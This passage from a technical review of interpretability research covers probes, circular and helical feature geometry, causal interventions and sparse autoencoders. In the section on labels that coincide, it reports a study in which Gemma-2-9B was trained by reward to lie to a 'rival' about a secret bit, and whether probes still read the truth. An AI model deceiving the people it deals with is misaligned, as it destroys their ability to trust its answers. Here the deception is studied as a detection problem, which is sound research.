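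They also tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months. They set Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which makes the corresponding entries of M zero, rather than deleting the sentences. The circle still appeared, with the months in the correct order, when they used 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A pattern shared by many words produces large eigenvalues, and changing 144 of 625 million entries barely affects them. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. If the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the zeros exactly, and the circle would disappear.

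### When a circle is evidence of a calculation

A language model would probably develop a circle of months whether or not it later used it. Word embeddings learned from the same text form the circle too, and they are only a table of vectors, with no procedure for answering a question such as "What month is four months after November?" A language model could answer that question by moving four places around the circle, but *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) found that in the language model OLMo-2-7B, the geometry of numbers and months forms long before the model can step through them.

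This affects the choice of null model. Twelve months can be arranged around a circle in 11!/2 orders, or about 20 million, if rotations and reflections don't count as different. Calendar order is extremely unlikely under a null model that shuffles the labels, but that comparison only rules out a random arrangement. If the claim is that the model calculates with the circle, a better baseline is word embeddings trained on similar text, which already have the months in order.

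Intervening along the curve gives more direct evidence. If a model uses position on the circle as a continuous variable, moving an activation part of the way round should change the answer by a matching amount. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) applies this kind of intervention to weekdays and months in language models. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B by moving the activation, early in the network, in equal steps around a closed curve through the seven days. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

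Points between two days didn't seem to represent times of day either. Moving along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but moving in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. The model could still calculate by jumping between these states, but the result is evidence against continuous rotation around the circle.

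The model's errors can also help show which procedure it uses. If it moves around a circle of months, questions that cross the new year should be no harder than others, because the step from December to January is like any other. Those questions should be harder if the model first adds the numbers and then converts sums above 12 back into a month. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of month questions correctly for intervals of up to a year, and that most of its errors were on questions that crossed the new year.

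Such questions could be difficult for other reasons, so the model's intermediate results are stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues moved activations from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. For "six months after August", the model tended to output 14, the sum of 6 and 8. When the activations came from month questions the model had answered wrongly, it still output the correct sum in 63% of cases. The researchers could not reliably find a circle where the model combined the two inputs; a circle for the answer appeared only several layers later.

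A shape that comes from the data can still be useful to a model. Hong and colleagues trained small language models with an extra term in the training objective that pulled the vectors for numbers towards a helix. In a 53-million-parameter model, this raised accuracy on unseen additions from 18% to 70%, averaged over training. Shuffling the numbers' positions on the helix made learning worse, so the correct arrangement mattered. The unshuffled helix hurt multiplication, and imposing it on a model without training didn't help.

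## What a linear probe can miss and what its success does not show

A linear probe is trained to predict a property the researcher chooses, so it can find low-variance features that PCA may miss. It can still miss a property that the network represents, and it can find one that the network never uses.

### Black and white in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Li and others trained to continue lists of Othello moves with legal ones. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they recovered the board from its activations with nonlinear probes but did poorly with linear ones, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear code. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried linear probes again with different labels. Each probe sorted every square into one of three classes:

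| Probe | Classes | Accuracy, lowest to highest layer score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

A piece's colour is the XOR of its ownership ("mine" or "yours" for the player about to move) and whose turn it is. If the network stores ownership and turn along two directions, a linear probe can read either one but not the colour.

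The 75% ceiling fits this explanation. Over a full 60-move game, about 46% of the squares are empty on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed each disc's colour would score about 73%.

The rules of Othello treat the two colours alike, so the network only needs to represent whose discs are whose. To test whether it uses this information, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream to turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the intervention. The network does encode the board linearly, but in a feature that the first researchers hadn't tried.

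Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also point out that whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on the choice of feature. If a neuron stored the square of the distance between two planets, the network would represent squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly. Someone who took this reasoning too far could explain away any failed probe by redefining the feature, so the steering result is better evidence than the 99% accuracy.

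### Three features in two dimensions

Relabelling can't repair every failure. Suppose that a network stores three features, with strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ of zero or more, on unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The activation is h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃, so the storage is perfectly linear. A linear readout b that always returned z₁ would need

b·a₁ = 1, b·a₂ = 0, b·a₃ = 0

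Adding these gives b·(a₁ + a₂ + a₃) = 1. But the three vectors sum to zero, so the left side is 0, and no such b exists. Adding a constant to the readout doesn't help, because the readout has to return 0 when all three features are off.

Now suppose we know that only one feature is active at a time. Every activation then lies on one of three rays from the origin. The ray identifies the feature and the distance from the origin gives its strength, so h = (−0.35, 0.61) can only be feature 2 at strength 0.7. This rule recovers the features exactly, but it is nonlinear. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the features are linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

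The gap between linear and nonlinear recovery could matter in large models, because the number of dimensions needed for linear readout grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) gives the example of a million features with 100 active at once. Nonlinear recovery would take about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096. The two recovery estimates are rough, because the unknown constants in the formulas are set to 1.

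In the worst case, the probes have to work for every possible combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proved that for a typical combination of k active features out of m, the number of dimensions only has to grow in proportion to k log m. With 100 features active at strength 1, in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the interference at any one probe has a standard deviation of √(100/4096), or about 0.16. A single probe would rarely be off by more than 0.5, but a million probes with 0.5 as the detection threshold would together produce roughly 700 false detections on every input. Superposition is therefore a smaller problem when looking for one feature than when trying to list them all.

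### Features in new combinations

A probe that makes no mistakes on its training data can also fail when familiar features appear together for the first time. In the three-feature example, the readout b = (1, 1/√3) gives b·a₁ = 1, b·a₂ = 0 and b·a₃ = −1, so it returns z₁ − z₃. Suppose the task is to decide whether z₁ is above 0.5, and the training data pair feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. A probe that outputs yes when z₁ − z₃ exceeds 0.5 is always right on these data. On the new pairing, it misses the case z₁ = 0.9, z₃ = 0.6. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misses three quarters of the cases in which the answer is yes.

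Training on all the pairings would not produce a perfect linear probe either. The answer is yes for both z = (0.6, 1, 0) and z = (0.6, 0, 1). The midpoint of their activations is (0.1, 0), which is also the activation for z₁ = 0.1 alone, where the answer is no. No straight line can put two points on one side and their midpoint on the other.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on simulated activations with 50 to 10,000 features, of which at most a few were active at once. They compressed the features into fewer dimensions using random directions. The label was again whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5. That feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during the test.

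They compared linear probes with SAEs and with sparse coding, which solves a new optimisation problem for each activation:

minimise over z: ½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of D are the feature directions. An SAE also has a dictionary of directions, but its encoder estimates all the strengths in a single pass. For both methods, a simple classifier then predicted the label from the strengths.

Given the true directions, sparse coding reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every size. When it had to learn the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With thousands of features, it was less accurate than the probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

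The main fault in the SAEs was the dictionary, since running sparse coding on an SAE's own dictionary did not meaningfully improve recovery. With 5,000 features, the cosine similarity between learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35 for both SAEs and sparse coding. The 97% result shows that the information survives compression, but nobody has the true directions for a language model.

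On eight text-classification datasets with activations from Gemma-2-2B, the methods scored similarly, with sparse coding at 95.8%, linear probes at 95.6% and SAEs at 94.6%. These tests didn't involve new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text. It remains unknown how badly probes on real language models fail on new combinations.

### Easy separation and control tasks

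A probe can also reach high training accuracy just because it has few training examples. If a layer has d dimensions and the researcher has at most d examples with linearly independent activations hᵢ, some weight vector w satisfies w·hᵢ = yᵢ for any labels yᵢ, even random ones. Since language model layers have thousands of dimensions, a perfect fit to a few hundred training examples is not evidence that the layer represents the labeled property.

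High accuracy on held-out examples rules out chance, but the probe may still have memorised individual words. A part-of-speech probe could learn that "walk" is usually a verb without learning anything about grammar, and this would help it on the held-out text because "walk" will appear there too.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, applies that tag wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

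selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 95% on random tags, memorisation could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between these two scores selectivity, and found that it was larger for linear probes than for MLP probes with similar accuracy on the real tags.

Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel and others noted in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a lookup table with no trained parameters can solve them for every word it has seen. The method also assumes that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by replacing the trained language model with a randomly initialised one, and control accuracy dropped substantially. Selectivity can therefore penalise a network for keeping track of which word it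 is processing.

### Labels that coincide with something else

A control task with random labels cannot show that the real label always coincides with another property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B. The probes reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. All 250 deductive questions came from one dataset, the inductive ones from another and the abductive ones from a third, so the probes could have been detecting vocabulary, layout or subject.

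Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probes detected only format, which goes beyond their evidence. They removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the dataset and two other format variables, and accuracy fell to chance. But the dataset and the reasoning label were the same variable, so removing one necessarily removed the other. Steering along the directions between the groups had no clearly larger effect than steering in random directions (p = 0.286), though they tried only 20 random directions. The experiment can't separate reasoning from format without questions of all three kinds of reasoning in the same format.

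The same ambiguity can make a probe appear to fail. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give have identical labels, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied in every rival conversation in the evaluation. The probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low AUROC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

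Those probes had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt stated the bit, they may have been detecting a copy of it. Even so, a score far below chance was not evidence that the information was missing. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

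### Removing a feature to see whether the network needs it

To find out whether a network uses what a probe has found, a researcher can try deleting it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) trains a probe with unit vector w, removes that direction from the activations,

h′ = h − (w·h)w

and trains another probe on what is left. It repeats this until no linear probe can predict the property, and then lets the rest of the network run. If the network gets worse at its task, the researcher concludes that it was using the property.

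If a model's accuracy falls after a probe is used to remove a concept from its representations, that doesn't always mean the model used the concept. The probe can also put weight on features that merely correlate with the concept, and the removal then deletes those too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) showed this with a text classifier that, by design, did not use the concept. Its accuracy on its main task still fell as the removal went on, so the test would have wrongly indicated that it relied on the concept.

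Deleting many directions can hurt a model's performance whatever they encode, so amnesic probing needs a comparison with deleting random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) made this comparison for three properties. For two of them, deleting random directions hurt performance more than amnesic probing's original procedure did. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, passed the comparison for all three. Giving the model the deleted property's true value also restored more of its performance after these methods than after the original procedure.

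A good deletion removes every trace of the property (completeness, C) and leaves everything else unchanged (selectivity, S). *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores both and takes their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has zero completeness, so its overall score is zero. More powerful interventions, including learned ones, tend to be more complete but less selective.

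### Comparing probe accuracy with causal effect

Some networks contain information that probes can read but the networks don't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) examined smaller versions of Othello-GPT. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger models. Its moves did not depend on the board representation that the probes read, though a four-layer model's moves did. One possible reason is that a one-layer model has almost no computation left to use the board after working it out.

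Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching in an image transformer that counted shapes. The network divides an image into patches and keeps one extra position, the CLS token, from which it reads the final answer. Huang and Chang trained probes to predict the count and separately patched activations between images with different counts:

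| Position | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patches containing an object | Weak probe accuracy; patching changes the count | Probe accuracy above 90%; patching has no effect |
| CLS token | Probe accuracy above 90%; patching has no effect | Patching changes the count |

Probing and patching results can disagree in either direction. The more surprising case is when patching changes the answer even though a probe largely fails. Huang and Chang copied the activation of an object from an image with two objects into the same place in an image that contained only that object, and the answer changed from 1 to 2. With larger counts, such transfers often moved the answer in the right direction without reaching the correct total, so the patches seem to carry a rough signal that a probe for the exact number largely misses.

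Patching the CLS token in the middle layers had no effect, and this result is harder to interpret. Huang and Chang suggest that later attention heads may still be writing to that token, which could cover up the patched information. They tested 20 pairs of simple synthetic images.

A single direction can also mix features that the model uses with features that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model followed instructions to answer factual questions falsely. They used an SAE to split the activation into features, then ranked the features once by how closely their directions aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

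When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that ranked highly on both lists, between 13% and 27% of the answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The comparison somewhat favours the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. On held-out data the gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%.

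Part of the gap comes from ranking features by alignment alone, since a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues also accounted for activity, the features that contributed most to the probe's score changed 17.6% of the answers. The probe was therefore a better guide to the model's behaviour than its weights suggested.

Probes that are perfectly accurate at every layer can't show where a computation happens. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found probes with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. How strongly linearly decodable information controls the output can also differ between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could recover category relations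 linearly from all four models it tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions had only weak control over the model's predicted words.

In other cases the two measures agree. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that steering along a learned direction for whether a model's answer was correct had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. The effect was specific to the learned direction in all six models tested. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a direction for language reliably switched the language several models wrote in. Removing the direction did not completely erase the models' information about language, so it was not the only place they encoded that information.

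### The case for and against nonlinear probes

The usual objection to using more powerful probes to find what linear probes miss is that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. A probe with one hidden layer can compute XOR from two stored inputs even if the network never combines them. In Othello, the list of moves determines the whole board, so a large enough probe could reconstruct the position from a plain record of the moves, and its success would not show that the network had computed the position.

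The main argument that a language model could work with features no linear probe can reach is that networks are nonlinear too. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out the kind of repeated correction that sparse coding uses. A linear probe is still a good test of what a single neuron can pick out, though a whole MLP layer can do more than its individual neurons. Garg and colleagues proved that adding an offset and an activation function to a linear probe, which makes it equivalent to a neuron, does not significantly increase the number of features that a layer can store.

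Comparing a probe's accuracy across layers can partly separate what the probe computes from what the network computes. In Othello-GPT, the accuracy of the nonlinear colour probes rose from 63% at the first layer measured to almost 99% near the end. The probes had the same design at every layer, so the improvement must come from changes in the activations. But the later layers could only have made ownership and turn easier for a probe to combine, so the improvement doesn't show that the network represented colour.

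Interventions don't settle this either. Li and others used their nonlinear probe to edit the board, and the network's moves changed to match, with an average of 0.12 errors. But the edit doesn't change whose turn it is, so turning a black disc white also switches it between "mine" and "yours", and the successful edits fitted both descriptions. So when only a nonlinear probe works, it is worth looking for a second variable, like the turn in Othello, that would make the feature linear.

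## Features stored as curves, circles or magnitudes

In Othello-GPT, better labels showed that a code that had seemed nonlinear was linear. Csordás, Manning and colleagues also tried new labels on networks that repeat a sequence of symbols, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), but none of the linear descriptions they tested worked for the smallest networks.

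### Storing position as a scale

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one symbol at a time and keep a list of N numbers, the state h, as their only memory. At each step

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

where uₜ is new content, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the gate zₜ sets how much of each entry the new content replaces. A network read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then had to output them in order, receiving each symbol it produced as its next input. All sizes from N = 48 to N = 1,024 repeated at least 95% of sequences without error.

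Csordás and colleagues first hypothesized that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. To test this, they trained a rotation of the state, assigned the rotated coordinates to positions, and swapped the coordinates for some positions between two sequences. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change at exactly those positions. Their second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring symbols.

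Both failed for the smallest networks, so the researchers looked at the gates. With N = 1,024, the gates of different entries closed sharply at different times, which froze each symbol in its own part of the state. With N = 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before. This suggested a third hypothesis:

h ≈ s₁e(first symbol) + s₂e(second symbol) + s₃e(third symbol) + …

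The vector e for a symbol is the same at every position, and only the shrinking scale s indicates where the symbol belongs. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

A case with two symbols, A and B, and scales of 1 and 0.4 shows why linear probes fail. All four possible states lie on one line, whatever the vectors e(A) and e(B) are. Measured along that line in units of e(A) − e(B), they fall at these points:

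| Sequence | BB | BA | AB | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the line | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |

A threshold at 0.7 identifies the first symbol. The second symbol is A at 0.4 and 1.4 but B at 0 and 1, so no single threshold can identify it, and extra dimensions don't help. Once the first symbol is known, subtracting its vector leaves only the second symbol's vector. A GRU can do this subtraction because it receives its own outputs as inputs.

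To test the idea, Csordás and colleagues replaced the symbol at position j by adding a rescaled difference:

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e(new) − e(old))

They learned the vectors e and a formula for the scale sⱼ, which is mainly exponential in j. The table gives the share of interventions that produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Intervention | N = 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
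| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

For N = 64, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences and an MLP probe recovered 4%, while a probe that subtracted one symbol at a time recovered 97%.

Size only partly explains why a small network uses scales. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many for separate directions in 64 dimensions, while an onion representation needs only 30 directions. But when Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs, a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences.

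The scale intervention also worked on the large networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates of those networks also close in sequence, so a mixture of decaying scales can approximate them. The intervention's success is therefore not enough to identify an onion, and the evidence for one in the small networks depends as much on the linear tests having failed. An onion is also a specialised form of memory, since it has to be read in order. Csordás and colleagues did not look for one in transformers.

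### Circles and helices

A circle departs from linearity much less. Engels and others reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, a pattern that word statistics alone can produce. If day k is at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), a linear probe can still pick out any single day, because a straight line can separate one corner of a heptagon from the other six. The probe can't recover the day's number exactly, since every linear function rises along one side of the circle and falls along the other. The best linear formula still explains 66% of the variance in the numbers 1 to 7, so a fairly good probe score doesn't mean the days lie along a line.

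Steering in a straight line is riskier. Monday and Thursday are three sevenths of a turn apart, or about 154°. The midpoint of two unit vectors an angle θ apart has length cos(θ/2), which here is cos 77° ≈ 0.22. The midpoint therefore has the right direction for a time between Tuesday and Wednesday, but less than a quarter of a real weekday's strength. For neighbouring days the length is 0.90, so the straight and curved paths are almost the same. Staying on the circle doesn't guarantee a meaningful result either. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the output jumped from one day to the next.

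A helix adds a straight coordinate to the circle:

n ↦ (n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reported that language models represent numbers as a helix, which combines a straight coordinate with circles of several periods, including 2, 5 and 10. The numbers 14 and 24 share a point on the circle with period 10 because they have the same last digit, but they differ on the straight coordinate. Each coordinate is a linear function of the activation, so linear probes can find the whole helix if they are trained to predict sines and cosines.

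Feucht and colleagues found these base-10 circles in Llama-3.1-8B even when the question was about months. They trained sine and cosine probes on ordinary additions, then used the probes' directions to change the sum inside a month question. The answer tended to change to the month matching the new sum. This is good evidence that the circles affect the answer, although the researchers had to increase the circles' strength tenfold and suggest that later layers may not depend on the circles alone. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Several algorithms could add numbers using such circles.

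In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights in Llama-3.1-8B to move its activations towards ideal circles, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on month questions with intervals of up to 95 months rose from 36% to 73%, about the same as with ordinary training on the answers. But copying only the improved circle coordinates into the original model raised its accuracy to just 37%. The training must have improved something else too, so the experiment doesn't show that untidy circles caused the model's errors.

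### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a curved feature. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and " aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues pair this prompt with one about element 50, where "tin" still fits.

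A person can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only tokens, without character counts. It has to count the characters in the current line so far, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't yet produced.

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, even though the average activations for each count do not lie along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues computed these averages for counts from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on them. Six components held 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisted curve that looked like a helix in the first three.

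The paper explains the curve as a compromise. With 150 counts on a single line, either neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish or the largest counts would need enormous activations. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while their activations stay similar in overall size.

Compression into a few dimensions also produces ripples. Neighbouring counts have similar activations, more distant counts have opposed activations, and counts further apart still have similar ones again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues from an ideal table of similarities, so their interventions are better evidence of a mechanism than the shape is.

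In one intervention, the researchers set the leading components to zero in an early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. In another, they changed the count of 42 in the aluminum prompt to some other count c:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation for count c. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. This is strong evidence that the model uses the count in that subspace. It doesn't establish that the curvature matters, because every replacement was itself an average from the curve.

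The attention heads give a better reason to think that the curvature matters. To decide how much weight to give an earlier token with activation h′, a head at the current token computes

score = (W_Q h)·(W_K h′)

Newline tokens carry a curve of their own for the width of the line they ended. Suppose, for simplicity, that the current count i and the line width k are angles ωi and ωk on a circle. If the head's matrices rotate the count by ωε, the score becomes

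cos(ω(k − i − ε))

which peaks when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If both numbers lay along straight lines, the score would essentially be the product i × k, which only grows as the line gets longer and has no peak near the boundary.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that rotate the curves in this way. One head is not enough, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The outputs of several heads with different offsets add up to a new curve that lies mostly in two dimensions and separates all the relevant distances. As before, setting this subspace to zero mainly affected newlines. Substituting a different number of remaining characters changed the prediction in the aluminum prompt.

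The last step is close to linear. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted newlines with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of its errors happen because Haiku can't always predict the next word.

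The model combines the outputs of several attention heads to count the characters since the last newline. Each important head in the first layer has outputs that lie almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added together. These heads estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token, and correct for long and short tokens. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads across the first two layers.

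This account led to a prediction about the model's behaviour. Some heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length drew the heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Of 180 different character pairs, most left the newline as the top prediction, and most of the few that disrupted it badly were related to code.

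Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with only probes and patching, and made little progress. They trained one-dimensional regression probes, did not distinguish the count from the line width, and did not expect the width to be stored only at newlines. They found the curve after a sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE, produced features each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55.

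### Looking for the same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports curves in several model families, but the models differ widely in how well they break lines. GPT-2 models predicted 12–20% of newlines correctly, compared with 64% for Pythia-410m and 71–78% for Gemma-2 models. Size can't explain GPT-2's low accuracy, because the largest GPT-2 model is bigger than Pythia-410m. Linear probes for the count reached an R² of 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2.

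In the stronger models, three principal components explained at least 94% of the variance between counts. T-Tech measured three of these models and found that the curve made one turn about every 155 characters. That length is less informative than it looks, because the text was 150 characters wide and PCA tends to produce waves about as long as the range of the data. T-Tech also did not intervene on the models.

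Todd and colleagues removed the three leading components in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, which made the model's line breaks much less accurate. Removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. This reproduces one of the main results from Haiku. They then trained the activations towards an ideal helix, again without rewarding correct line breaks, and the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. As with the months, copying only the tidier helix into the original model barely helped, reducing the error to just 12.9.

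Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, looked for the rotating heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model for sentences of a given length and found three heads whose combined output grew as the end approached. The same heads were active when a prompt contained several random strings of equal length. The vectors these heads compare lay on two curves, one for the stored length and one for the current position, aligned so that equal values matched best. This is the closest match to the Haiku mechanism, although two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study.

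Other kinds of counting give less consistent results. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They report one-dimensional curves for bracket depth and table columns, two or three dimensions for code indentation, and no orderly curve for the size of numbers.

The bracket result is weaker than it sounds. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 differed clearly, so the first component may mostly separate "outside any bracket" from "inside one". Bassi and Tomar tested whether replacing the leading directions reduced a probe's performance, which doesn't show whether the replacement changes the model's output.

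In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed the curve while training a small transformer only on line breaks. The curve emerged at the same time as accurate predictions. Removing the subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve formed.

### How sparse autoencoders divide up a curve

An SAE can add its directions but not subtract them, which makes a circle awkward to describe. Two directions can reach only the wedge between them. Three directions 120° apart can reach every point, but a point on the circle halfway between two of them needs a strength of 1 on both, for a total of 2. If the dictionary instead has a separate direction for each day of the week, each day needs only one direction with strength 1. A penalty on total strength therefore favours tiling, in which many local features each cover a small stretch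 of the circle.

Ten features tile the character count in Haiku, each covering a wider range than the last. Two or three are active at a time, and combining them reproduces the curve well. Dictionaries of different sizes learned very similar features, so this tiling doesn't seem to be an accident of training.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, compare tiling with a neater alternative they call capture. An SAE captures a curve that occupies k dimensions when one fixed group of at most k features can rebuild every point on it. They prove that capture follows from accurate reconstruction if the dictionary contains k directions that span the curve's subspace and the overlap between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). For k = 6, the limit is 1/11. The proof concerns an idealised decoder and assumes that the dictionary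 already contains those k directions, so it doesn't show that training will find them.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on synthetic data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. The result depended on how many features could be active at once. With very few, the SAEs split the shapes among unrelated groups of features. With about four, they captured many of the shapes. With more, several redundant features responded to each point, and no small group accounted for the whole shape. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution.

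In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, five kinds of SAE all showed dilution, meaning that adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a curve even when the features far outnumbered the dimensions it occupied. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active once a decade, while others responded to the decade. Someone who examined these features one by one could label each sensibly and never notice that together they described a curve.

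Bhalla and colleagues also steered Llama between the average activations for different values, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the possible answers changed smoothly. This is evidence that the positions of the averages matter. They take it as evidence that the curves affect the model's behaviour, but they report no comparison between straight and curved paths, which would be hard to tell apart for neighbouring weekdays.

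It may be possible to put the pieces of a curve back together afterwards. Features that tile one curve can point in quite different directions, so grouping them by direction doesn't work well. Bhalla and colleagues instead recorded whether each feature was on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fitted a model from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

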